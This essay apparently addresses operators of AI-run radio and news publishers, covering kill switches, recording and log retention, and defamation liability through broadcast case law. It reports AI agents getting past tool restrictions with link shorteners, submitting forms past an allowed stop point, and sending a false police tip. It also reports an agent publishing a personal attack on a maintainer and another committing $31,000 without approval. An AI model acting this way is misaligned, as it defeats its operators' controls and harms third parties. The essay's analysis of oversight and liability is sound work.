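Anthropic's findings are a good reason not to rely on telling an agent to stop. The company traced most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls "persistence". As Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains, this means that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction and carries on. In some cases it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In a different test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but it sometimes submitted them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

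The stop control should therefore work at the point where material leaves the operator's systems, and the agent should have no access to the control. For a radio station, this means a switch on the streaming server that replaces the agent's sound with something else. For a website, it means cancelling the password the agent uses to publish. Both work regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

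A switch that cuts only the broadcast may not be enough. The Andon agents could also post on X, take calls and spend money, so with the audio off they could still have bought more protest songs or argued with strangers. The operator should list every outlet the agent can reach and have one control that closes them all. That control also has to cover recordings that people can play later, since the BBC found at Glastonbury that keeping a performance off its on-demand service did not take down the live feed. On X, the company could turn off Grok's replies and leave its other services running. That is useful because people hesitate less to use a switch that does not shut down the whole business.

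### A stop procedure

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the stream without asking permission, including the most junior person in the room and any outside contractor listening that night. If someone stops it by mistake, the audience misses an hour of chat between songs. Waiting when the stream should have been stopped can do much more harm. The owner should promise in writing that nobody will get into trouble for stopping too early, and keep that promise after the first false alarm.

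Software can act alone when a sign is clear enough, but a person needs to judge the rest. The time limits in the following table are my suggestions for a small station.

| Sign | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions or model version differ from the approved ones | Software stops the stream | At once |
| The monitor's signal disappears | Software stops the stream | At once |
| The agent tries an action that is not on its list | Software blocks it and alerts the person on duty | At once |
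| Someone confirms that a slur, false alarm tone or serious accusation has gone out | Anyone on duty stops the stream | Three minutes |
| The checker holds three items in an hour | The person on duty reads them and decides | 15 minutes |
| A phrase or sentence passes its limit | The person on duty listens and decides | One hour |
| The mix of topics shifts | The editor reads 20 recent items and decides | The same day |

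The three-minute limit comes from the FCC's rule on transmitters and has no special significance for speech. A presenter says about 450 words in that time. The limit is useful because the operator can test it. Once a month, without warning, someone should press the switch and time how long each outlet takes to go quiet. If a station's website keeps publishing for 20 minutes, it is better to discover this in a drill than in a real incident.

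If nobody answers an alarm within its time limit, the software stops the stream. The FCC similarly requires a station to have either a person who can act or equipment that takes it off the air automatically. Otherwise, the agent could carry on while the editor slept through the alarm. For the slower alarms, this will sometimes silence a station that was only covering a flood, but I would accept that with one person on call.

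While the agent is off, the station plays backup music and approved introductions. It needs enough of these to last a weekend, because the person who can restart the agent may be away until Monday. The backup must still relay official emergency alerts, as any unattended station must. Stopping is easier for a website, which can remove whatever caused the stop, leave its other articles up, and add a note that it has paused new ones.

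The person who stopped the stream should also send a notice the same day to anyone directly affected, even without a full explanation. A message to the Philadelphia police on 28 September could have said that an AI system had sent them a false tip with no name attached on 18 July, and that more details would follow.

### Restarting

The agent should be easy to stop and harder to restart. The owner names one or two people who may restart it, and the person who was in charge when it failed should not make that decision alone. People will be tempted to switch it back on as soon as the bad item is gone, especially if advertisers are waiting.

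An agent that has drifted will probably drift again if it restarts with the same memory. A station that had only been switched off and on again would still have the catchphrase in its notes hundreds of times. The operator should restore a copy of the notes from before the trouble, or clear them, and accept that the agent will forget some regular listeners.

After July 2025, xAI deleted the instructions that had caused the problem, tested Grok on simulations of the posts that had set it off, and added more monitoring and more checks before each release. Anthropic set a stricter condition, turning off live internet access for all its internal tests until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny reported. That condition is the better model because it applies to the monitor as well as the agent, and a better monitor may catch mistakes beyond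 the one that was found and fixed.

A small station can apply both tests in an afternoon. It runs the offending items through the checker and the monitor to make sure an alarm now goes off at the right time. It then gives the agent 50 practice assignments, including the kind that went wrong, and someone reads all the results. If these are acceptable, the agent can go back on the air at the start of a shift, with every item held for a person to review on the first day. At the station in the example, a full schedule would mean reviewing more than 400 items, too many for one editor, so the agent should return with one or two programmes and get the rest back over the following week.

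## Keeping a record of what was published and why

Anthropic found its model's false tip to the police by reading old transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them. A publisher needs similar records of its output. A radio bulletin is gone once it has aired, and a website can change an article at any time, so nobody can judge a complaint without an as-published record, which is a timestamped copy of exactly what the public received.

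### Why stations record themselves

One April morning, a listener complained about offensive language on Forth Valley Radio, a community station in Scotland. Ofcom asked for the recording, but the station didn't have one. According to RadioToday's *Forth Valley Radio found in breach of licence over missing recording*, the station's automatic recorder had broken and presenters were recording their own shows by hand. That day's presenter was ill, so the station ran automated programmes for six hours and nobody was there to record them. Ofcom found that the station had breached its licence but could not assess the complaint itself.

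An AI station is unstaffed every night, so its recorder has to work without supervision. If the recorder fails, the software should switch to backup music, as it would if the drift monitor failed.

The record must also capture what the audience received. Ofcom's *Retention and production of recordings* (2022) reminds stations that recordings must be of the output as broadcast, not of the online stream or the studio computer. Ofcom (2023) found Revolution Radio in breach for keeping only a studio recording. Such a recording can differ from the broadcast because a DUMP button removes words after they leave the studio. Similarly, an agent's script may differ from what people hear or read if the speech software misreads a figure or a phone alert cuts off half a headline. The operator should use a separate program to save the site and the audio as the public receives them.

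| Country | What stations must record | How long they keep it | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK television | Every programme | 60 days | Ofcom could require up to 90 |
| UK radio | Every programme | 42 days | None; 42 is the legal maximum |
| Canada | Everything broadcast | Four weeks | Eight weeks if the regulator gives notice of a complaint or investigation in time |
| Australia | News and discussion of politics or current affairs | Six weeks | 60 days from the broadcast after a complaint |

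The British periods come from the licences. Ofcom's standard licence for television channels sets 60 days, and a radio licence quoted by Ofcom (2022) sets 42. The legal limits are in section 334 of the *Communications Act 2003*. For Canada, the Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* give the periods for radio, and Government of Canada rules for discretionary television services match them. The Australian rule is in the Broadcasting Services Act, which CBAA's *Governance*, a guide for community stations, reproduces. (The summary in ACMA's *Politics and current affairs on TV and radio*, from the Australian regulator, says 60 days after the complaint, but the Act counts from the broadcast.)

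Stations must hand over copies of their recordings "forthwith" in Britain, "without delay" in Canada and free of charge in Australia. BizAsia's *South For You "in serious breach" with Ofcom* reports that the British-licensed channel South For You committed a breach because it had kept its recordings in India and could not get them to Ofcom promptly. The operator of an AI publisher could have the same trouble if its only logs are on a developer's servers, and the developer may delete them sooner than the operator expects.

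These periods are short because complaints about broadcasts arrive quickly. RadioToday's *Ofcom updates broadcast licence breach procedures for radio and TV* reports that Ofcom now requires complaints within 20 working days. That leaves Ofcom about two weeks to ask a radio station for the recording. But people may read a web article for years. Anthropic took 72 days to find its false tip, and by then a British television station could lawfully have deleted a recording of the same age. An AI publisher should therefore keep the as-published record for as long as an item is online and for at least a year afterwards. A year is also the usual time limit for a libel claim in England.

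Australia has a useful rule for disputes that last longer. Anyone who expects to use a recording in court can require the station to keep it until the case ends by sending a written notice. The notice lapses if nobody sues within three months.

### The American exception

The United States has no general rule that stations must record what they air. The FCC used to require programme logs, which listed what a station had broadcast, but it dropped them for commercial radio in 1981. In 1984 it stopped requiring detailed programme lists from commercial television stations, which then had to report only a few community issues each quarter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Critics described in the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Deregulation of Radio* said listeners had lost their main tool for challenging a station. The quarterly list is a poor substitute because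 the station chooses what goes on it.

In *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps (2004) objected that the FCC usually told people who complained about indecency to supply a recording or transcript or have the complaint dismissed, although investigating was the agency's job. That year the FCC proposed making stations keep recordings, and suggested 60 to 90 days. Broadcasters called the plan expensive and unconstitutional (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004), and the FCC never adopted it.

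The broadcasters' best argument was that few complaints failed for lack of evidence. Radio World's *FCC Proposes Program Recording Rules* reports that from 2000 to 2002 the FCC received 14,379 indecency complaints about 598 programmes and rejected 169 of them, about 1%, because they lacked a tape, transcript or excerpts. However, most complaints must have concerned a few notorious programmes that many people had recorded. If each of the 169 was about a different programme, the FCC turned away complaints about 28% of the programmes. The figures also leave out people who had no tape and did not bother to complain.

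Cost is a much weaker objection now. A year of continuous radio at ordinary streaming quality takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

### What a recording leaves out

A recording proves what a station said and when, but not why, so an AI publisher's operator also needs to store evidence of how each item came about.

After scandals over phone-in competitions in 2007, British viewers had good reason to doubt that broadcasters were counting their calls fairly, and a recording of the programme could show only who had won. Ofcom's television licence now requires channels that use premium-rate phone lines for votes or competitions to keep the data on entries for at least two years. An independent checker must follow votes or entries through every stage from receipt, and a named director is responsible for this work. An AI publisher's audience can't see its process either, so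 two years is a reasonable period for its records too.

The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's financial regulator, lists what regulators and customers need to know about an AI agent: "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result" (quoted in Reed et al.). For a publisher, that means keeping the following along with the as-published copy.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What it helps to settle |
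|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions | Everything sent to the model, including the agent's stored notes | Whether someone told it to write this |
| Sources | A copy of each page as the agent retrieved it | Whether the error came from outside |
| Tool calls | Every search, message and form, in order | What else the agent did |
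| Drafts | Each version before release | When the error first appeared |
| Checks | Each score, and the rules and threshold in force | Why the item got through |
| Human decisions | Who approved or released the item, and how long they had it open | Whether anybody read it |
| Later changes | Every edit and deletion, with the old text | How long the error stayed up |

The record should include a copy of each source, not just a link, because the page may change later. The agent should be unable to edit the record, and the operator should be able to prove that nobody else has edited it. One cheap way to do this is to compute a digital fingerprint of each day's record, a short code that changes if any character does, and send it to an outside lawyer every night.

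### The EU's log rules

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or border control. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply them and the organisations that use them must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, sets a different period. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for these systems, so the start date may have changed.

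A system intended to influence how people vote counts as high-risk, unlike an ordinary AI news site. A political campaign's automated news outlet might therefore have to keep logs even if a commercial outlet covering the same election does not.

Even a site that voluntarily followed the Act's log rules would also need to record its output, as broadcasters do. The Act's logs are for spotting risks and monitoring how a system runs, and they need not include a copy of what the public saw. Reed and colleagues also point out that most duties on organisations using high-risk systems concern care and process. Such an organisation must have monitoring in place, but it is not required to guarantee that no harm will follow.

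### Tracing one false sentence

Suppose an AI station's 7 a.m. bulletin on 3 March includes the sentence "Police have charged Councillor Anna Reeve with fraud." The police have actually charged a different person, Alan Reeve. The councillor hears about the bulletin from a neighbour and complains on 20 March.

If the operator has kept only the output, it can confirm the sentence and when it aired, that the station repeated the claim at eight and nine, and that the website carried it until 9.40. That is enough for a correction and an apology. But the operator cannot tell whether a source named the wrong person, the agent confused two people, a listener planted the story or an editor typed it in. Blocking the source would not help if the agent was at fault.

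With the full record, the operator can follow the error from one stage to the next:

1. The stored court list says that "A. Reeve, 46, of Mill Lane" faces a fraud charge. It does not mention a councillor, so the source was correct.
2. At 6.41 the agent searched for "A Reeve" and the name of the town, and opened the council's page about Anna Reeve.
3. The draft from before that search has "A. Reeve, 46". The next draft has "Councillor Anna Reeve".
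4. The checker found support for the charge in the court list and for the councillor's title on the council page. It did not test whether the two pages were about the same person.
5. The story should have waited for the editor, because it made a damaging claim about a named individual. But on 1 March the editor had exempted court reports from that rule, after approving several dozen in a row.

The operator can now restore the rule and improve the checker. It can also search the records for other court stories in which the agent took a name from a second page. If it finds anyone else the station wrongly accused, it can correct the story before that person complains.

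The agent may also have left a note such as "identity confirmed on council website". The operator should keep the note but not rely on it, as with any explanation from a model. A better test is to rerun the same assignment many times. Suppose the agent confuses the two Reeves in 30 of 200 runs, but in only two of 200 after the operator tells it to match an age or address before linking two names. The missing instruction was then a large part of the problem, and the two remaining errors are a good reason to keep a person in charge of such stories. This test requires the original model version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

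### Personalised output

The tracing example assumed that every listener heard the same bulletin. Ofcom (2026) mentions a BBC Sounds trial that used AI to make personalised audio streams. If 10,000 people each get their own news bulletin, the operator may be unable to find the one a listener is complaining about.

Keeping every bulletin is still feasible. At low audio quality, 10,000 five-minute bulletins take up about 12 gigabytes a day, or 720 gigabytes for 60 days. Low quality should be good enough for judging a complaint, and Ofcom dropped a proposal that stations' recordings must be of "broadcast quality". Each bulletin could carry a reference number that the listener can quote, so the operator can find it without storing a list of who heard what. The operator also needs to be able to search every version, because one copy would not show how many other people heard the same claim.

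### Personal data in the logs

The full record is more sensitive than the output. It contains listeners' messages and phone numbers, and the accusations that the checker or editor stopped. A station that rightly refused to broadcast a rumour about a teacher would still have the rumour on file, perhaps in several drafts. If someone stole or leaked the record, it could do the harm that the checks had prevented.

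European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, with exceptions for journalism and for defending legal claims. The operator might therefore delete rejected drafts and listeners' contact details after 60 days unless there is a dispute, and keep the records of published items for the full two years. Few people should have access, and the system should log each time someone opens a file. When a person persuades the station to remove a false story, the station should take down the public page but keep a locked copy, since that person may need it as evidence.

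### Evidence against the operator

A careful operator also creates evidence that others can use against it, which gives firms an incentive to monitor less. In the example, the log proves that the editor relaxed a rule two days before the station accused an innocent councillor, and her lawyer would want to see it. Evidence gathered for one regulator can also expose a firm to action by others. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank whose monitoring for the financial regulator uncovers bias, which could put the bank in breach of financial, data protection and AI rules.

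One remedy is to require all operators to keep the same records, so that a careful operator no longer has more on file than a careless one. Ofcom has moved in this direction by applying its recording condition whether or not it has received a complaint. But an operator can store everything and read none of it, so the requirement needs to include reading a regular sample, which WHBI's owner neglected to do.

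There also has to be a penalty for missing records. In Britain, when a recording is missing, Ofcom can find a breach of the recording rule but cannot decide whether the broadcast broke the content rules. A station that has seriously broken the content rules may therefore be better off losing the recording. Penalties do not always change a station's habits. RadioToday's *Preston community radio station in breach for third time* describes a licensee that had broken the recording rules twice before, and Ofcom responded that it might monitor the service in future.

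A regulator or court could instead infer that a missing record would have supported the complaint. This would remove the advantage of losing the tape but would be harsh on an operator whose equipment had failed. American federal courts draw that inference from lost electronic evidence only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it, and an operator that never kept logs would usually avoid the inference under that test. Canada's industry complaints body takes a middle course. It found a Montreal station in breach for a missing tape in *Failure to Retain Logger Tapes Is Violation of Membership Requirement* (2005), but three years later it excused two Quebec stations, citing unusual circumstances.

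The best arrangement is probably a fixed duty combined with a presumption that the complainant's account is right if the record is missing. The operator could avoid the presumption by showing that it reported the failure before it knew of any complaint. Data protection law similarly requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. Operators should also get some credit for errors they find and report themselves. Britain's data protection regulator promises to consider self-reporting when deciding penalties, and without a similar promise the councillor's station would have little reason to look for the other two people.

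### A regulator that can read everything

Nobody reads most of the records that broadcasters keep or file. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (2025) complained that its regulator demands more reports than it has the resources to review, and shelves them once they arrive. A month later, the association asked to supply television logs only on request, according to The Wire Report's *CAB requests elimination of monthly TV logs, proposes audit-based compliance model* (2025). Logs supplied on request would be enough to investigate a complaint, but not to find problems nobody has complained about.

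Language models could make it practical to read everything. In June 2026 Ofcom announced a pilot to test whether they can analyse content at scale, starting with news. A second test covers online material, for Ofcom's work on keeping certain content easy to find. Ofcom has not said that the results will count in decisions about breaches. It already uses an AI translator with its recording service when it handles complaints, so a British WHBI would find it harder to avoid scrutiny by publishing in a foreign language.

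RadioToday's *Ofcom's AI News Trial Explained* (2026) suggests that regulators could move from occasional spot checks to systematic scanning. They could then detect drift, which a single complaint rarely reveals, or notice that 40 stations using the same model had all begun to make the same mistake. Ofcom would not need recordings from the stations, because the Communications Act lets it make its own to supervise programmes.

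False alarms would limit what the software could do. If 300 stations each aired 100 news items a day and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, Ofcom's staff would have to review 300 harmless items a day, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Ofcom warns that AI systems without proper oversight can become "black boxes" whose decisions are hard to contest. When the software flags an item, the station should therefore receive the passage in question, the rule it may have broken and a decision by a named person.

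Systematic scanning would also make it easier to abuse a regulator's power. Almost any station that broadcasts all day will break some minor rule eventually, and an official who disliked its politics could search years of output for violations. The regulator should publish the rules it will check before scanning begins, and then run the same search on every station.

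## Who pays when unscripted output harms someone

A full record can show how an AI station came to accuse Councillor Reeve of fraud, but she will also want someone to pay for the damage to her reputation. Under strict liability, the station would have to pay however careful it had been, while under negligence it would pay only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. American judges have disagreed since the early 1930s about which rule suits live radio, where a station can broadcast a slander before anyone there has heard it.

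### A speech, an ad lib and a Senate candidate

On the eve of Nebraska's primary election in August 1930, Richard Wood read a political speech on KFAB, a station in Lincoln. He called the state's attorney general, C. A. Sorensen, "a mad man and a fool" and accused him of protecting illegal gambling. KFAB had not asked to see the speech. Its announcer was in the studio but paid no attention, and nobody used the switch that could have cut Wood off instantly. The judge told the jury that a station was not responsible if it had honestly taken due care. The jury awarded Sorensen one dollar from Wood and nothing from KFAB.

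In *Sorensen v. Wood*, Goss (1932) rejected that instruction for the Nebraska Supreme Court. A newspaper that prints a libel by honest mistake still has to pay, and Goss saw no reason to treat a radio station better. This standard is close to strict liability. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1932) reported that stations soon began enforcing rigid rules on political broadcasts for fear of similar suits.

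The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a different view of an unscripted joke. In 1935 NBC rented its studio and a network of 26 stations to an advertising agency for a show starring the comedian Al Jolson. NBC approved the script, and the performers followed it exactly in rehearsal. During the live show, a golf champion said he got his first job at the Summit Hotel, and Jolson replied, "That's a rotten hotel." A jury awarded the hotel $15,000.

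*Summit Hotel Co. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (Kephart, 1939) overturned the hotel's award because nobody at NBC could have expected Jolson's unscripted remark or stopped it. Kephart noted that newspaper staff, by contrast, can read an article and withdraw it at any time before the paper reaches the seller. NBC owed the hotel reasonable care, which it had taken by choosing a responsible advertising agency and checking the script. Kephart added that a station is generally liable if its own employee or agent makes such a remark, but this rule did not apply to NBC because Jolson worked for the agency.

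The third case settled the exception for candidates, whose speeches a station may not censor. A. C. Townley, a candidate for the Senate in North Dakota in 1956, used his equal time on WDAY to accuse a farmers' organisation of plotting to set up a Communist "Soviet" in the state. The organisation sued. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY*, Black (1959) wrote for the Supreme Court that stations could not censor even libels. The court held, by five votes to four, that the station was immune, since it would be "unconscionable" to punish a station for doing what the law required.

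### Callers without a delay

In 1964 the Supreme Court made defamation much harder for public officials to prove by requiring them to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. The court later extended the rule to other public figures and explained that a publisher is reckless if it had serious doubts about the truth and published anyway. State courts then had to decide whether a station was reckless if it put callers on the air without a delay.

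WBOX, a station in Bogalusa, Louisiana, chose narcotics as the topic for its phone-in on 3 April 1968. An anonymous caller accused by name a local doctor of writing illegal prescriptions, a drugstore manager of filling them and a pizza restaurant of selling the drugs. The announcer asked several times who was calling and then thanked the caller. WBOX's manager knew that delay equipment existed but thought the station could not afford it. Landry (1971), in *Snowden v. Pearl River Broadcasting Corp*, found this reckless and upheld awards totalling $11,500. He compared it to broadcasting an anonymous accusation without checking it. The programme's sponsor, a dairy, owed nothing because it had no control over the show.

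A caller to a station in Cheyenne, Wyoming, said that Bob Adams, a frequent candidate for office, had lost his job as insurance commissioner because of dishonesty. The station owned a delay machine but was not using it. Thomas (1976), in *Adams v. Frontier Broadcasting Company*, ruled that airing the call without a delay was not reckless, because a station that airs a call instantly has no chance to form doubts about it. Thomas also feared that compulsory delays would tempt stations to cut opinions they disliked, and noted that the FCC had decided in 1971 not to require delays on phone-ins.

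The day before a local election in Massachusetts, a radio host who had a seven-second delay deliberately aired a call asking whether candidate Nicholas Pacella had once stolen building materials. Pacella lost the election, and a jury awarded him $15,000, but the trial judge set the award aside. Dreben (1984), in *Nicholas P. Pacella vs. Milford Radio Corporation & another*, agreed with the judge, partly because nobody can check an accusation in seven seconds.

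| Who spoke | What the station could have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A political speaker with a script, 1930 | Read the script first, or cut him off | Liable even if careful |
| A performer hired by an advertising agency, 1935 | Nothing in time | Not liable |
| A candidate for the Senate, 1956 | Nothing lawful | Immune |
| A caller accusing private citizens, 1968 | Buy a delay machine | Liable |
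| A caller accusing a politician, 1972 | Switch on the delay | Not liable |
| A caller accusing a candidate, 1975 | Press the button | Not liable |

In the first four cases, the station was liable if it could have prevented the harm. This rule fits the results better than it fits the judges' reasons, since Goss thought care was irrelevant. The last two stations won even though they could have cut the call, because the law protects speech about public figures more strongly. A station was usually liable only if it could have prevented the harm, but after 1964 that was no longer enough to make it liable.

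An earlier case, *Coffey v. Midland Broadcasting Co* (1934), fits less well. It concerned a Kansas City station that had relayed a defamatory network programme from New York. The station had probably had no chance to review the programme, but a federal court in Missouri still thought the station was publishing "to the world", unlike a telephone company carrying a private message. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the station had to pay.

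The operator of an AI publisher has more power to prevent harm than any of these stations had, because it can read every item before release and no law forces it to publish any of them. This makes a strong case for liability when the person harmed is a private citizen, like the doctor in Bogalusa.

Public figures would have a harder time winning, because an operator that doesn't read its agent's stories has no doubts about them. Thomas's reasoning would protect such an operator, but Landry's would treat its failure to look as reckless. Dreben's argument about the seven seconds would not help an operator that could have held the story for an hour. A politician could also argue that an operator that knows its agent invents accusations has reason to doubt each one it publishes. The operator would reply that every newspaper knows it makes mistakes, and that knowing this is different from doubting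 a particular story. No leading case has settled this.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called crabby-rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change because matplotlib does not accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that the post accused him of insecurity and of guarding his own territory, and that it also circulated on GitHub, where the project's developers work.

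The agent's operator later came forward. According to Shambaugh's report, summarised in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the operator had allowed the agent to look for bugs, propose changes, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not read the post before publication. The operator had therefore authorised blogging but had never approved this post, and the operator of an AI publisher is in the same position with nearly every article.

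Shambaugh would probably have struggled to win a defamation suit even if a person had written the post, because calling someone insecure is an opinion, and American law mostly protects opinions. But the agent could just as easily have claimed that he took bribes. The agent had also submitted code to another project, SymPy, whose contributors realised that their AI policy assumed a person was responsible for every contribution. If an agent's operator stays anonymous, the victim may have nobody to sue, which is another reason for an AI publisher to name its legal owner.

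### Dividing the fault by stage

Yao proposes that courts divide an incident like this into stages and ask at each one whether the agent was still doing its job. The main evidence would be the interaction log, which holds much the same information as a publisher's full record. A court would use it to answer four questions about the step that did the harm:

1. Had a person given the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harm?
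3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as harming a third party, without asking for confirmation?

In the matplotlib case, the first stage was lawful, since anyone may ask an agent to fix bugs and blog about it. At the second stage, the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, which was not part of its job. Yao compares this to what lawyers call a "frolic", when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes and the employer is no longer responsible for him. At the third stage, the agent published the attack without asking anyone. Yao compares the agent here to an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work and whose client is generally not liable for the methods.

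Both comparisons shift liability from the user towards the company that built or deployed a system able to publish damaging claims without review. The operator would still share the blame if it knowingly gave the agent wide freedom or ignored warning signs. Yao does not specify what percentage each party would bear.

The method works well on the false story about Councillor Reeve. The log shows that the agent was writing a court report, as instructed, so it had not abandoned its task. It also shows that the editor had relaxed the review rule, so the station would bear much of the blame.

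But the two comparisons fit a publisher poorly. A non-delegable duty exists to override the usual rule about contractors. WHBI's brokers were independent businesses, and its licensee was still responsible for what they aired. The frolic comparison would excuse an operator in the cases where its agent behaved worst, even though a presenter who drops the playlist to slander a neighbour is still using the station's transmitter.

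Yao's rules make more sense for someone who sends an agent on an errand than for an AI publisher, whose mistakes mostly harm other people. In another of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He was the main victim.

The stages would be more useful for dividing the cost after the victim has been paid. Councillor Reeve should not have to wait while two companies argue over her case. She could collect the full amount from the station, which could then use the log to claim part of it from the developer, for example if an unannounced change to the model had caused the mistake.

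### Recent suits over AI-written falsehoods

Most of the prominent American suits are against companies that run chatbots or search engines, so they say little directly about AI publishers. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters faced a claim of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had warned its users about errors, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had lost anything. (Harrison, in *If the Bot Lies, Who Pays?*, places the ruling in a federal court in 2024, but it came from the Gwinnett County Superior Court.)

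An AI publisher could not count on winning for the same reasons OpenAI did against Walters. The false story about Walters reached one sceptical journalist, who never published it, while an AI news site publishes its stories to the public. As Harrison tells radio hosts, the legal trouble starts when someone distributes the output, and "the computer said it" is no defence.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case than Walters had. It sued Google in 2025 over a false claim in Google's AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River blames the summary for cancelled contracts, so it may be able to prove a financial loss. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

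Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. The case set no precedent because Meta settled in August, and the company took him on as an adviser. He sued Google in October over false accusations that included sexual crimes, and Google asked the court to dismiss the suit.

Courts outside the United States may move faster. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* (2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website. Google had argued that users could check the answers, but the court treated the summaries as part of Google's own business. The ruling may be overturned on appeal. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

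The German reasoning would apply even more easily to an AI publisher, which chooses its own subjects and presents each article as its own work.

### Section 230

An American operator might try to invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Under this law, no provider or user of an online service counts as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", so a newspaper is not normally liable for a reader's comment on an article.

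To claim protection under Section 230, the operator would have to argue that the developer's model is the content provider and that the operator only passes on its words. That is difficult because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The operator chose the subjects, wrote the instructions and connected the model to the site, so it is probably at least partly responsible for each article. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Harrison considers the question unsettled for developers, and no controlling decision has settled it for operators.

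Section 230 should still protect some material on an AI publisher's site. If a listener posts a false accusation in the comments, the listener is the author and the operator is only the host. If the agent turns that comment into a news item, the new wording is the agent's, and the operator will probably lose the protection. An operator should therefore keep listeners' posts separate from its own stories and label them. Section 230 covers only online services, so it does not protect FM broadcasts.

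### What each rule would cost

To illustrate how the two rules differ, suppose an AI station publishes ten defamatory items a year and each does $20,000 of harm. Holding and checking its stories would cost $60,000 a year and prevent nine of the ten. The delay is worthwhile because it avoids $180,000 of harm.

| Rule and choice | Cost of the delay | Damages the station pays | Harm the victims bear | Total cost |
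|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no delay | $0 | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligence, with delay | $60,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Strict liability, no delay | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability, with delay | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

Under negligence, a station that skips the delay pays for the nine of the ten harmful items that reasonable care would have stopped. In practice, a court might make it pay for all ten, because nobody could tell which item the delay would have missed. A station that uses the delay has taken reasonable care, so it pays nothing and the tenth victim goes uncompensated. Under strict liability, the station pays every victim, whether or not it used the delay.

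In this example, the station saves $120,000 by installing the delay under either rule, so strict liability adds no incentive to install it, but it encourages the station to look for other precautions. Suppose a $5,000 program that compares names and ages would stop the tenth item. Under strict liability, the station would save $15,000 by buying it. Under negligence, the station would have little financial reason to buy it unless a victim could convince a court that every reasonable operator would have done so, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

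Strict liability can also close a station that is worth keeping. If this one earns $70,000 a year before paying for the delay and any damages, it makes $10,000 under negligence but loses $10,000 under strict liability. If its free local news is worth another $30,000 to listeners, the town is still better off with the station, because the total benefit is $100,000 and the total cost is $80,000.

The example assumes that every victim sues, but most would not spend years in court over $20,000. If fewer than a third of them sue, skipping the delay becomes cheaper for the station under either rule. For example, if a quarter sue under strict liability, the station would pay $50,000 without the delay and $65,000 with it. Private lawsuits alone may therefore give a station too little reason to be careful.

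A small operator may also be unable to pay damages. Kephart rejected insurance as an answer to strict liability because he doubted that stations could buy it at a reasonable price. The market has changed since 1939, and Yao notes that one insurer launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao also suggests that insurers could charge less for systems with good logs and confirmation steps. An operator should check that its policy covers defamation in articles nobody read before publication, since a policy written for human journalists may not.

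### The free-speech case against strict liability

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states may not impose liability for defamation without some fault, at least where the subject is of public concern. That rules out strict liability for most news reporting, so Goss's 1932 rule would fail today. Private citizens who sue must usually prove negligence, and some states require them to prove more.

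English libel law is stricter. Taking care or meaning well is generally not a defence, although a publisher can defend itself by proving the statement true. It can also rely on a public interest defence, but only if it reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. An operator that has not read an article will find it hard to show that it held that belief.

Opponents of strict liability worry that publishers will avoid risky subjects altogether. Black warned in the WDAY case that stations liable for candidates' speeches would cut anything even slightly objectionable, and the rigid rules that stations adopted in 1932 suggest that he was right. An AI publisher could avoid risky subjects more thoroughly than any station. Its operator could tell the agent never to mention crime, doctors or named officials, and readers would not know what they were missing. Strict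 liability would make the operator pay for each false story it published but not for the true stories it dropped.

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) makes a similar argument for AI developers. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, relies on a case about two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide. They sued the publisher and lost because the court feared that liability for wrong information would stop people from writing useful books. Tone thinks that if developers were liable for every harmful answer, they would block whole subjects, since no company can read everything its chatbot writes.

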